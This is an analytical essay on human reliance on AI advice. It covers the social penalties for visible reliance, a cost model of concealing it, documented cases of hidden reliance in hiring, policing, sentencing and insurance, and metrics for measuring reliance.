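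Using AI can make people seem less competent. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found in four experiments with 4,439 participants that people expect others to judge them as less competent and less motivated if they use AI at work, and that others do judge AI users this way. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

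Most of these studies concern people who had AI produce something for them, such as code or a cover letter. Using AI for a second opinion may also make people look less competent. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) mentions an experiment in which doctors thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. His own experiment directly tested the effect of visible reliance.

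Almog hired 450 freelancers through the website Upwork to sort 50 blurred photographs into categories such as "bear" and "boat". The workers chose a category, saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85 percent of the time, and could then switch to it or keep their own answer. A personnel specialist scored each worker, and a better score improved the chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that she had been told to judge them only on their likely accuracy in the same task.

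Workers switched in 30.5 percent of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2 percent when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. To get the most answers right, a worker should switch whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own answer. Workers who expected a penalty for switching apparently kept some answers they were less than 85 percent sure of. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good record did not help.

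The workers had reason to worry. Almog later asked some of them to score one another, and based part of their pay on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. Even so, they marked a worker down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

These workers could not hide their reliance, so they relied less and got more answers wrong. A legal rule that made reliance visible could have the same effect on doctors, some of whom already reject correct advice too often.

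Almog also found that some workers wanted to hide how much they relied on the AI. He told workers whose reliance was visible that their public feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, and asked whether to include this. About 30 percent asked him to leave it out. The rest accepted it, even though he had warned them that heavy reliance might concern future employers.

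People may also hide AI use when they answer surveys. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students how much they and their peers used AI. The students reported about 30 percentage points less use for themselves than for their peers. Kale attributes the gap to shame, but KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that people might exaggerate their AI use to an employer who wants them to use it, and Imas agrees that context matters.

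### When hiding reliance pays

A simple model can combine the legal and social costs. Consider a decider who has relied on AI advice and now chooses whether to say so. Her choice depends on six quantities:

- *D* is the cost per case of relying openly, including notices, extra checks and lost trust.
- *p* is the chance that the case leads to a legal claim.
- *L_o* is her expected loss per claim if her reliance is open.
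- *L_h* is her expected loss per claim if it is hidden.
- *q* is the chance that someone detects the hiding.
- *S* is the sanction, meaning everything that detection costs her, such as a fine, professional discipline or a ruined reputation.

Relying openly costs her *D* + *pL_o* per case on average. Hiding it costs *pL_h* + *qS*. Hiding is cheaper when

*qS* < *D* + *p*(*L_o* − *L_h*).

The right-hand side is what she saves by hiding, and the left-hand side is the expected punishment. Suppose *D* is $20, *p* is one in a thousand, *L_o* is $100,000, *L_h* is $60,000 and *q* is 1 percent. Hiding saves her the $20 plus a thousandth of the $40,000 difference between the losses, or $60 in total. With a 1 percent chance of detection, the sanction has to exceed $6,000 for hiding to cost her more than it saves on average.

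The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the example | Hiding saves per case | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $6,000 |
| Detection rises to 10 percent | $60 | $600 |
| Detection falls to 0.05 percent | $60 | $120,000 |
| Claims are ten times as common | $420 | $42,000 |
| Claims are a tenth as common | $24 | $2,400 |
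| Openness costs nothing | $40 | $4,000 |
| The two expected losses swap | −$20 | No sanction needed |

If hidden advice comes to light only in lawsuits, and in only half of those, the chance of detection falls to 0.05 percent. The 1 percent chance in the main example therefore depends on someone also checking cases in which nobody has complained. Without such checks, the sanction would have to be twenty times as large.

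When claims are rare, $20 of the $24 that hiding saves comes from *D*. If applicants are never likely to sue a recruiter, she has little reason to care what a jury would think of her and much more reason to care what her manager thinks. Malpractice insurance has a similar effect on doctors. If an insurer pays the damages, the difference between *L_o* and *L_h* matters less to the doctor, although she still bears the extra work and the loss of trust. Price and colleagues advised doctors to ask their insurers how their policies treat medical AI, which would also affect this calculation.

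The model leaves out the response Almog observed, which was to rely less on AI. A doctor who would be harmed by disclosing AI use, and who risks a sanction for hiding it, may override good advice or never open the AI result. A larger sanction makes hiding less attractive but doesn't reduce the harm from disclosing, so it could push some doctors to rely less on AI.

### When claiming reliance pays

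In the last row of the table, the incentive is reversed. If a claim costs $60,000 when reliance is open and $100,000 when it is hidden, being open reduces the decider's expected losses by $40 per case, which is more than the $20 it costs her. She therefore discloses her reliance without any threat of punishment. In general, being open saves her money overall when *L_h* exceeds *L_o* by more than *D* divided by *p*, which is $20,000 in this example. If claims were a tenth as common, the gap would have to exceed $200,000.

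But the same gap gives people who did not rely on the AI a reason to say that they did. Dr Osei made up her mind before she opened the AI result. If a patient sued her, she could reduce her expected loss by $40,000 by saying that the software had misled her. She would tell this lie only after a claim arrived, so she would avoid the daily drawbacks of openness in all her other cases. Even if the patient's lawyers could expose half of such lies, being caught would have to cost her more than $80,000 to deter her.

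Nobody has measured which of the two losses is larger. The juror studies compare following advice with overriding it, but not open reliance with hidden reliance. The closest substitute for hidden reliance is the version of the CT case without AI, because jurors who never heard about the software would see the case that way. Suppose that losing at trial costs a radiologist $1 million and that her chance of losing equals the share of participants who sided with the patient. Her expected loss would be $500,000 if the jury knew the AI had also missed the bleed, and $560,000 if it knew nothing about the AI. Openness would save her $60,000, well above the $20,000 needed. If the jury also heard the AI's error rate, the saving would be about $230,000.

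The same method gives a sanction more than three times as high as in the main example for a radiologist who overrode a correct flag and hid it. She would expect to lose about $750,000 if the jury knew about the flag and $560,000 if it did not. At one claim per thousand cases, hiding the flag would save her roughly $190 per case, so with a 1 percent chance of detection the sanction would have to exceed $19,000 to deter her. A law that punished only hidden reliance would not cover this kind of hiding, because she did not rely on the AI.

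These estimates could easily be wrong. Participants answered an online survey individually rather than deliberating as a jury, and they knew only that the radiologist and the AI had agreed. They might be harsher on Dr Lund if she testified that she had noticed the patch and dropped her doubts because the AI found nothing.

A reliance rule would also change the losses themselves. The jurors in these experiments applied the ordinary duty of care, under which relying on the AI created no extra obligation. If reliance triggered a duty to check the advice, a doctor who admitted relying on it would also admit that she had owed that duty, and the patient could ask what she had done to fulfil it. That would raise *L_o*, perhaps above *L_h*. The rule could therefore create an incentive to hide reliance, although current evidence suggests that none exists now.

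Making the developer pay would have the opposite effect. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares liability rules in a mathematical model of someone who uses AI advice to decide whether to do something risky. If the user has to pay for any harm, she checks the advice whenever checking is worth the effort, but the developer has no reason to make the system more accurate, because buyers cannot see its accuracy and won't pay more for it. If the developer has to pay for harm whenever the user followed the AI's advice, the developer invests in accuracy, but the user may adopt the AI partly to avoid paying for harm herself.

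De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the user is liable unless she checks the AI's output, in which case the developer pays. A court must be able to verify that she checked, and it also matters whether anyone else can learn what she found. Suppose a surgeon gains $500 from an operation that has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm and costing her $2,000 in reputation. The expected harm to patients is $5,000, so she should not operate without good reason to think that this patient is safe. If the AI recommends the operation and the developer would pay for any harm, her expected loss is only $200, so she gains by operating. She would still gain by operating if she checked the recommendation and found it worthless, as long as nobody else could learn the result. If the developer pays whether or not she checks, she has no reason to spend anything on checking.

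## Ways reliance has been hidden

The known cases of hidden reliance on AI advice came to light because a reporter obtained internal records, a patient sued, or a company explained its design frankly. They show how people have hidden reliance, but not how common this is, since successful concealment goes undetected. Motive is also hard to establish, because people leave AI out of a record for many reasons besides avoiding a legal duty.

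### Declaring the tool outside the rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is a well-studied example of a rule that depends on reliance. It bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

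The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Suppose an employer judges applicants on an AI rating, their experience and an interview. The employer needs an audit if the rating counts for 40 percent and the other two for 30 percent each, but not if the rating counts for 32 percent and the others for 34 each, even though it uses the same software and may well hire the same people. Few recruiters work with explicit weights, so the employer decides for itself which factor mattered most. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgment, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024).

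Enforcement began in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have emailed their notices to applicants, put the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or still been searching for an auditor. Some may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that their tool was exempt, or paid for an audit and kept the results to themselves. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which nobody can count a missing audit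 as a violation without knowing whether the law applied to that employer.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger search, has the same problem. It found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and contrasts this with an industry estimate that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software. But some of that software may do little more than store applications, and a company can use a ranking tool without giving its output enough weight for the law to apply.

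Some evidence suggests that the definition itself kept audits off websites. An auditor told Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, that several of his clients set their audits aside after the city issued its final rules in April 2023. The clients said people were involved enough in their decisions for the law not to apply. 23 of the 26 employers that answered the survey by Wright and colleagues also said the law did not apply to them.

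This may have been legal. If recruiters really gave the score less weight than some other factor, their employer didn't have to publish anything. But civil society groups had warned the city that employers could declare themselves exempt, and people who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition.

Other employers gave invalid reasons. In some of the statements that students found, companies said they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other factor. A lawyer quoted by Fleischer-Black was unsure whether the law covers software that only narrows the pool of applications before a person makes the final choice. The City of New York's rules include the example of an employer that needs an audit even though it uses the tool only for early screening.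 The employer whose recruiter opened 20 of 500 applications would probably need an audit too, because the software's output was the only factor for Ms Adeyemi, who was ranked 300th.

The clearest concealment in New York was of audit results, though it had a different purpose. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. These audits divide the rate at which the tool selects people from each group by the rate for the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8, although auditors believed that many tools on the market would fail that test. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

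Companies that commissioned an audit and withheld it probably feared giving evidence to someone suing them for discrimination. They were not denying that they relied on the software. The city could fine them up to $1,500 a day, in theory as much as $547,500 a year, but only if it found out.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of them never reached the department responsible.

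Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results, not hidden tools. Companies that had declared themselves exempt were not in the sample.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, though, because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used.

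The chance of detection may now be rising. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a stronger interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the city asks.

### Crediting another source

Facial recognition software compares a photograph from a crime scene with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. Police departments commonly describe such a match as a lead. A detective who follows the lead still has to explain in the arrest report how she came to suspect the person, but many reports have left out the software.

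For The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters asked more than 100 police departments for records and received material on more than 1,000 investigations over four years, from departments in 15 states. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. Police in Evansville, Indiana, said they had recognised a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photographs, but internal records showed that facial recognition had helped.

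Wording that hides reliance on AI can mislead a judge as well as a defendant. In 2022 a Louisiana detective swore in an affidavit that a "credible source" had advised him to look at Quran Reid, a 28-year-old from Atlanta. The source was facial recognition software. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana, and he spent six days in jail before his lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole on his face and the man in the image did not. A judge reading the affidavit might reasonably have asked how the source knew Reid, but had no reason to ask how often the software picked the wrong man.

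Crediting a witness can hide reliance on facial recognition software even when the witness is honest. The software finds people who resemble the suspect. If detectives put one of them in a photo line-up, a witness may well choose him because of that resemblance, and the police can then truthfully report that a witness identified him. The identification looks like a second piece of evidence but partly repeats the software's mistake. Detroit agreed to restrict this practice in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up.

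Police in Miami, which kept better records than most cities, ran 2,500 facial recognition searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. The Washington Post found that only about one in 16 of those arrested had been told about the software. The reporters could not reach everyone, and police ran some of the undisclosed searches for purposes other than identifying a suspect, such as finding the social media accounts of someone they already suspected. Even so, the county's chief prosecutor said that police had not told her office about the software in the vast majority of cases, and both the police and her office promised to change their policies.

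Most departments did not explain why they kept quiet. The strongest evidence of intent comes from Coral Springs, Florida, where a message attached to every search result told officers, "Please do not document this investigative lead." Leaving the software out of reports was therefore a policy, though the motive is less certain. A deputy chief said that Florida law exempts investigative techniques from public disclosure and that the department would reveal the source if someone asked during a criminal case. But a defendant who doesn't know the software was used wouldn't know to ask.

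Pflugerville, Texas, explained that its officers don't list every database and tool they use. A Minnesota public defender suspected that police wanted to avoid arguments in court about whether the software was reliable. Her suspicion had some support, because a judge there had recently excluded a facial recognition result over its reliability, but she was inferring the motive as a defense lawyer.

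A few departments said that they never arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match and so don't have to disclose it. This makes disclosure depend on how heavily the police relied on the software, and lets the police judge that themselves. Their assurance is also hard to accept for departments in general. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* reports that the newspaper's follow-up investigation found 23 departments with detailed enough records to check, and that 15 of them had arrested people identified by software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

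Disclosure can make a case harder to prosecute. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, accused of an armed robbery, was entitled to information about the software that had helped identify him. The New York Police Department had run the search and refused to provide the information, so prosecutors reduced the charges. Arteaga, who maintains his innocence, had by then spent four years in jail, and he pleaded guilty to get home to his children.

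No federal law regulates police use of the technology, but a clear state rule can apparently work. Colorado has required disclosure since 2022, and police in Arvada gave The Washington Post documents showing that they had disclosed every use since then. Local bans in Austin and San Francisco, however, led officers to quietly ask neighbouring police forces to run searches for them. New York detectives got around their own department's restrictions by getting help from a fire department investigator in a protest case that a judge dismissed in 2025.

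### Adding independent reasons afterwards

The defendant in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, knew that software had been used in his sentencing. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The scores put him at high risk. In court, the trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the COMPAS scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

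Loomis objected that he could not examine how the program worked, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. At a later hearing, the trial judge said he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor can the scores be the determining factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that the ruling allowed judges to *consider* COMPAS but not to *rely* on it.

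A judge can respond to the requirement to state independent reasons in two ways. She may see a high score, read the rest of the file and find that it doesn't support prison, because the defendant has a short record, a job and a family who will take him in. The requirement has then changed the outcome, because she has no independent reasons to give. Another judge may see the score, decide on prison, and then search the file for reasons that sound sufficient. When judges send people to prison, their written explanations could be identical whether they found their reasons before or after deciding.

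Judges can also easily find reasons besides the score, since almost every criminal file contains an offence that a judge can call serious, and most people facing prison have done something wrong before. These reasons may not be independent of the score, because COMPAS takes account of criminal history. A judge who cites both the score and the history may be counting the same convictions twice.

The trial judge in *Loomis* may have been right that the scores made no difference. He had mentioned other reasons at sentencing, before anyone challenged him, which counts in his favour. But he gave his assurance only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and he could not remake the decision as if he had never seen the scores. Nothing in the case suggests that he was dishonest. But the rule rewards the same statement whether a judge deliberated or is rationalising, even unknowingly.

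### Nominal review and missing records

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna had been meeting that requirement. A system called PxDx compared the code for each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims where the two did not match its list. Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Internal records showed that they had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues did not open the patients' files.

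Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software that did not use AI. It said the reviews covered mostly inexpensive services and took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Whether PxDx used AI matters less than it may seem, because a doctor can defer to a list of codes as easily as to a neural network. It is fair to say that reviews after treatment did not deny anyone care, but patients still received the bills.

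Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The patients' plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the judge was not persuaded that signing off on the software's results would count as that decision. In that ruling, the judge assumed, without deciding, that the patients' allegations were true.

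The dispute over UnitedHealth's software, nH Predict, is more directly about reliance. The program estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company had stopped paying for care on the date the program predicted, over the objections of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the program only helps staff and families plan, and that doctors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let the families argue that the company had broken its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

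The families say that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. Very few patients appealed, and those who did probably had the strongest cases, so the figure can't be applied to all denials. Better evidence of reliance came from the health news site STAT, which reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted. If that is right, the company set staff a target for agreeing with advice that it describes as a guide. A case manager would find it hard to treat the prediction as one consideration among many while her performance depended on matching it.

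In both cases, a trained person was formally responsible for the decision, and the evidence against the insurer came from outside the patient's file. A patient would have read in her rejection letter that a doctor had reviewed the claim. The time logs and staff targets suggested otherwise, but she would not have seen them without a leak or a lawsuit.

Drafting police reports with AI can remove even that evidence. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, began selling Draft One, a program that turns body-camera audio into the first draft of a report. The officer edits the draft, fills in gaps and signs it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the program did not keep the original draft. Once the officer had moved the text into the final report, nobody could tell which sentences the software had written.

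The software's missing draft matters when an officer testifies. Suppose a report says that a man "reached toward his waistband", and the video is too dark to show whether he did. If the officer wrote those words, they record what she remembers. If the software produced them from something she shouted at the time, and she left them in, they may be an error that she has since come to believe. The draft would help a defence lawyer question her about the words. It would also help an honest officer, because it could show that she had corrected the software elsewhere.

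In a recorded discussion, an Axon product manager said that the company deliberately did not store the draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. That explains the design, but it doesn't show that any officer wanted to hide anything. Axon says officers must review and approve every report and remain responsible for what it says, as they were when they typed reports themselves.

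California responded with Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An officer who uses AI to write any part of a report must disclose this in the report, name the program, and sign a statement that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Her department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings were used to generate the draft. Because any use of AI to write the report triggers these duties, a department cannot avoid them by arguing that the software's contribution was minor.

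A saved draft shows what the officer changed. It reveals less about the sentences she left alone, because she may have checked them against the video or never read them. The law also depends on the department knowing that she used AI. An officer who pastes her notes into a chatbot on her own phone breaks the rule, but the department has no reason to look for a missing first draft.

### Whether the rules caused the hiding

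A reliance rule causes concealment only if people would have been more open without it. The best test would compare the same people before and after such a rule took effect, and New York's employers are the closest example. Several set their audits aside when the final rules gave them reason to think they were exempt, which suggests that the threshold changed what they published. But they were willing to explain their reasoning, at least to their auditor, so their behavior is better evidence of avoidance than of concealment. The employers that withheld finished audits had more to fear from discrimination law, and they would have had the same motive to withhold them under a rule that ignored reliance and required every user of hiring software to publish an audit.

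Police had been leaving facial recognition out of their reports even though relying on it triggered no general duty. Habit, secrecy about methods and fear of a court challenge are plausible causes. Some departments excused the omission by claiming that a match was never the *sole* basis for an arrest, though they might have stayed silent anyway. Axon said it discarded drafts to spare its customers the work of disclosing them, a reason that would apply however much an officer had relied on the software.

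Cigna's case is the most troubling example for supporters of a reliance rule, even though the rule there required a doctor's review and did not mention reliance. Saving money explains why the doctors spent so little time on each claim, but not why Cigna involved them at all. Without the review requirement, an insurer that trusted its software could have let it reject the claims openly. The requirement gave Cigna a reason to put a doctor's name on decisions that, by the reporters' account, the software had already made.

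*Loomis* could have a similar effect on judges, since they know from the ruling in advance what they need to write. Their written reasons can't show whether it has, because those reasons don't show what the judges would have decided without the score.

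## How to measure reliance

Researchers have two ways to estimate what a decider would have done without the advice. They ask her for a judgement before she sees the advice and compare it with her final decision, or they hide the advice in randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions in those cases with the rest.

Asking people how much they relied on AI advice is easier but less informative. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often. But the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it.

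### Why agreement misleads

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, each showing an unclear patch that is either a bleed or an imaging flaw. She records a first judgement, sees the AI result and then records her final decision. Later tests show what each patch was.

Her first judgement matches the AI's answer in 900 cases. In the other 100, the AI is right in 60 and wrong in 40. After seeing the AI's answer, she switches to it in 54 of the 60 and in 20 of the 40. When the AI's answer matches her first judgement, she always keeps that judgement.

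Her final decisions agree with the AI in 974 cases (900 + 54 + 20), or 97.4 percent. A patient's lawyer could present that figure as proof that she rubber-stamps the software's results, yet the advice changed only 74 of her decisions, or 7.4 percent. Agreement would have been 90 percent if she had never changed her mind and 100 percent if she had copied every AI result. This ten-point range between no reliance and total reliance will shrink as AI systems improve, because a competent radiologist and an accurate system seldom disagree.

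*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) calls this overlap the major disadvantage of the usual measures. The paper adds that there is an ethical difference between a doctor making a mistake because of the AI's advice and making the same mistake on her own.

### Counting the decisions that change

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions the decider switched to match the AI, divided by the number of initial disagreements. It therefore leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start. The radiologist switched in 74 of 100 initial disagreements, a switch fraction of 74 percent.

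Some decisions are numbers, such as a drug dose or a probability of default. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a loan officer first puts the risk of default at 10 percent, sees an AI estimate of 30 percent and settles on 25, the officer has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice. The weight of advice is therefore 15 ÷ 20, or 75 percent. Ignoring the advice gives zero and adopting it fully gives 100 percent. The formula doesn't work when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. A high weight also doesn't prove that the advice changed the outcome. If the bank refuses loans only when the estimated risk is above 40 percent, this applicant gets the loan either way.

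Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a pair of measures:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to wrong advice ÷ cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong

The radiologist scores 90 percent on relative AI reliance, meaning that she switches to the AI's answer in 90 percent of the cases where she is wrong and the AI is right. Her relative self-reliance is only 50 percent, because she abandons her own correct answer in half the cases where the AI is wrong.

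| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 974 of 1,000 decisions | 97.4% |
| Decisions the advice changed | 74 of 1,000 decisions | 7.4% |
| Switch fraction | 74 of 100 disagreements | 74% |
| Relative AI reliance | 54 of 60 disagreements where the AI was right | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 6 of the same 60 | 10% |
| Relative self-reliance | 20 of 40 disagreements where the AI was wrong | 50% |
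| Over-reliance rate | 20 of the same 40 | 50% |

Researchers don't agree on how to calculate the over-reliance rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no settled set of measures. Its formula divides by all the disagreements, which would give the radiologist 20 percent instead of 50. An older approach counts every wrong AI answer that becomes the final decision, including those where the person made the same mistake unaided. If she and the AI were both wrong in 40 of the 900 matching cases, that approach gives 60 out of 80 wrong AI answers, or 75 percent. An expert witness could therefore truthfully put her over-reliance at 20, 50 or 75 percent.

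Schemmer and colleagues tested their two measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answer switched to correct advice in 29.6 percent of the cases where they needed it and resisted wrong advice in 71.9 percent. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, the rate of switching to correct advice rose to 38.9 percent, an increase that just reached statistical significance, while the rate of resisting wrong advice barely changed. These participants mostly had the opposite problem from the radiologist, because they rejected good advice.

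Keeping the two figures apart matters because a combined score can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people rejected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent) than without them (40.0 percent). They had probably just become more willing to follow any advice, which raises the combined score when most of the advice is right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a sharper trade-off, in which explanations with examples produced more relative AI reliance than explanations that listed features, but less relative self-reliance than no explanation.

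All of these measures except agreement treat the first judgement as what the decider would have done without the advice. She might have corrected some of her 60 mistakes by looking at the scan again, in which case the switch fraction overstates the AI's influence. The fraction can also understate that influence. Suppose Dr Lund enters "no bleeding" as her first judgement but plans to call a colleague about the patch, then drops the idea when the AI finds nothing. This is recorded as a match, and Schemmer and colleagues exclude matches because nobody can tell objectively whom the decider relied on. But if the call would have changed her mind, she relied on the AI.

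### What bad reliance costs

Counting wrong advice that people followed judges them with hindsight. If an AI system is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and nothing on the scan shows which 60, the sensible policy is to follow it every time and accept 40 mistakes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid calling this over-reliance. They define the reliance level as

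Pr(final decision = advice | advice ≠ first judgement),

the probability that the decider follows the advice given that she initially disagreed. In a two-option case this is the switch fraction. What is new is the standard of comparison, an ideal decider who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A person over-relies if she follows the advice more often than the ideal decider would.

Guo and colleagues then ask how much a person loses by following advice too often or too seldom, and how much by following it in the wrong cases. Their method needs four scores, which are easy to work out for the radiologist's 100 disagreements if every correct answer earns one point:

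- *R₀* is the score from always following the better source. Here that is the AI, which gets 60 right.
- *B* is her actual score, 74 (54 good switches and 20 good refusals).
- *R* is the ideal decider's score. If the scans hold enough information to settle every case, it is 100.
- *Rₘ* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as she does, 74 times. That person would follow it in all 60 cases where it is right and in 14 where it is wrong, and score 86.

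The loss from relying too much is (*R* − *Rₘ*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*) = 14 ÷ 40, or 35 percent of the possible gain. The loss from relying in the wrong cases, called discrimination loss, is (*Rₘ* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*) = 12 ÷ 40, or 30 percent. She achieves the remaining 35 percent.

An ideal score of 100 is unrealistically high, since some scans are too blurred for anyone to read. Guo and colleagues treat a figure like this as an upper limit and estimate a lower one by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group.

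One reanalysis covered three published experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decider would have, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance when explanations failed to help. But the reanalysis found that relying too much reduced participants' performance very little, and that most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

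Those people needed to know which questions the software tended to get wrong, and a warning to trust it less would have helped them little. If doctors are similar, a court learns more by asking whether a doctor knew where the software tended to err than by asking how often she agreed with it.

### How much the human adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from the other side and measure the human's contribution. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a decision *X* with possible outcomes *x*, it is

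*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A decision equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit, and a decision that always goes the same way has an entropy of zero. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the human's decision *X* once the AI output *Y* is known. When the human has the final word, her share of responsibility is

*H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*).

Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean causal contribution, not legal liability. In their measure, a person's share of responsibility ranges from zero, when the AI output perfectly predicts her decision, to 100 percent, when the output does not help predict it at all.

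Suppose the AI reports a bleed in half of the 1,000 scans, and the radiologist's 26 final disagreements are split evenly between the two answers. Her decisions then have an entropy of one bit, and about 0.17 bits remain once the AI result is known, so her share is 17 percent.

If she had stuck to all her first judgements, the same formula would give her only 47 percent, although the AI would have had no influence on her. She and the AI would still agree on 90 percent of scans because both are usually right. The formula shows how much a human reviewer adds to what the AI output already predicts, which is useful to a hospital wondering whether the reviewer makes any difference. But like the agreement fraction, it can't show whether she relied on the AI.

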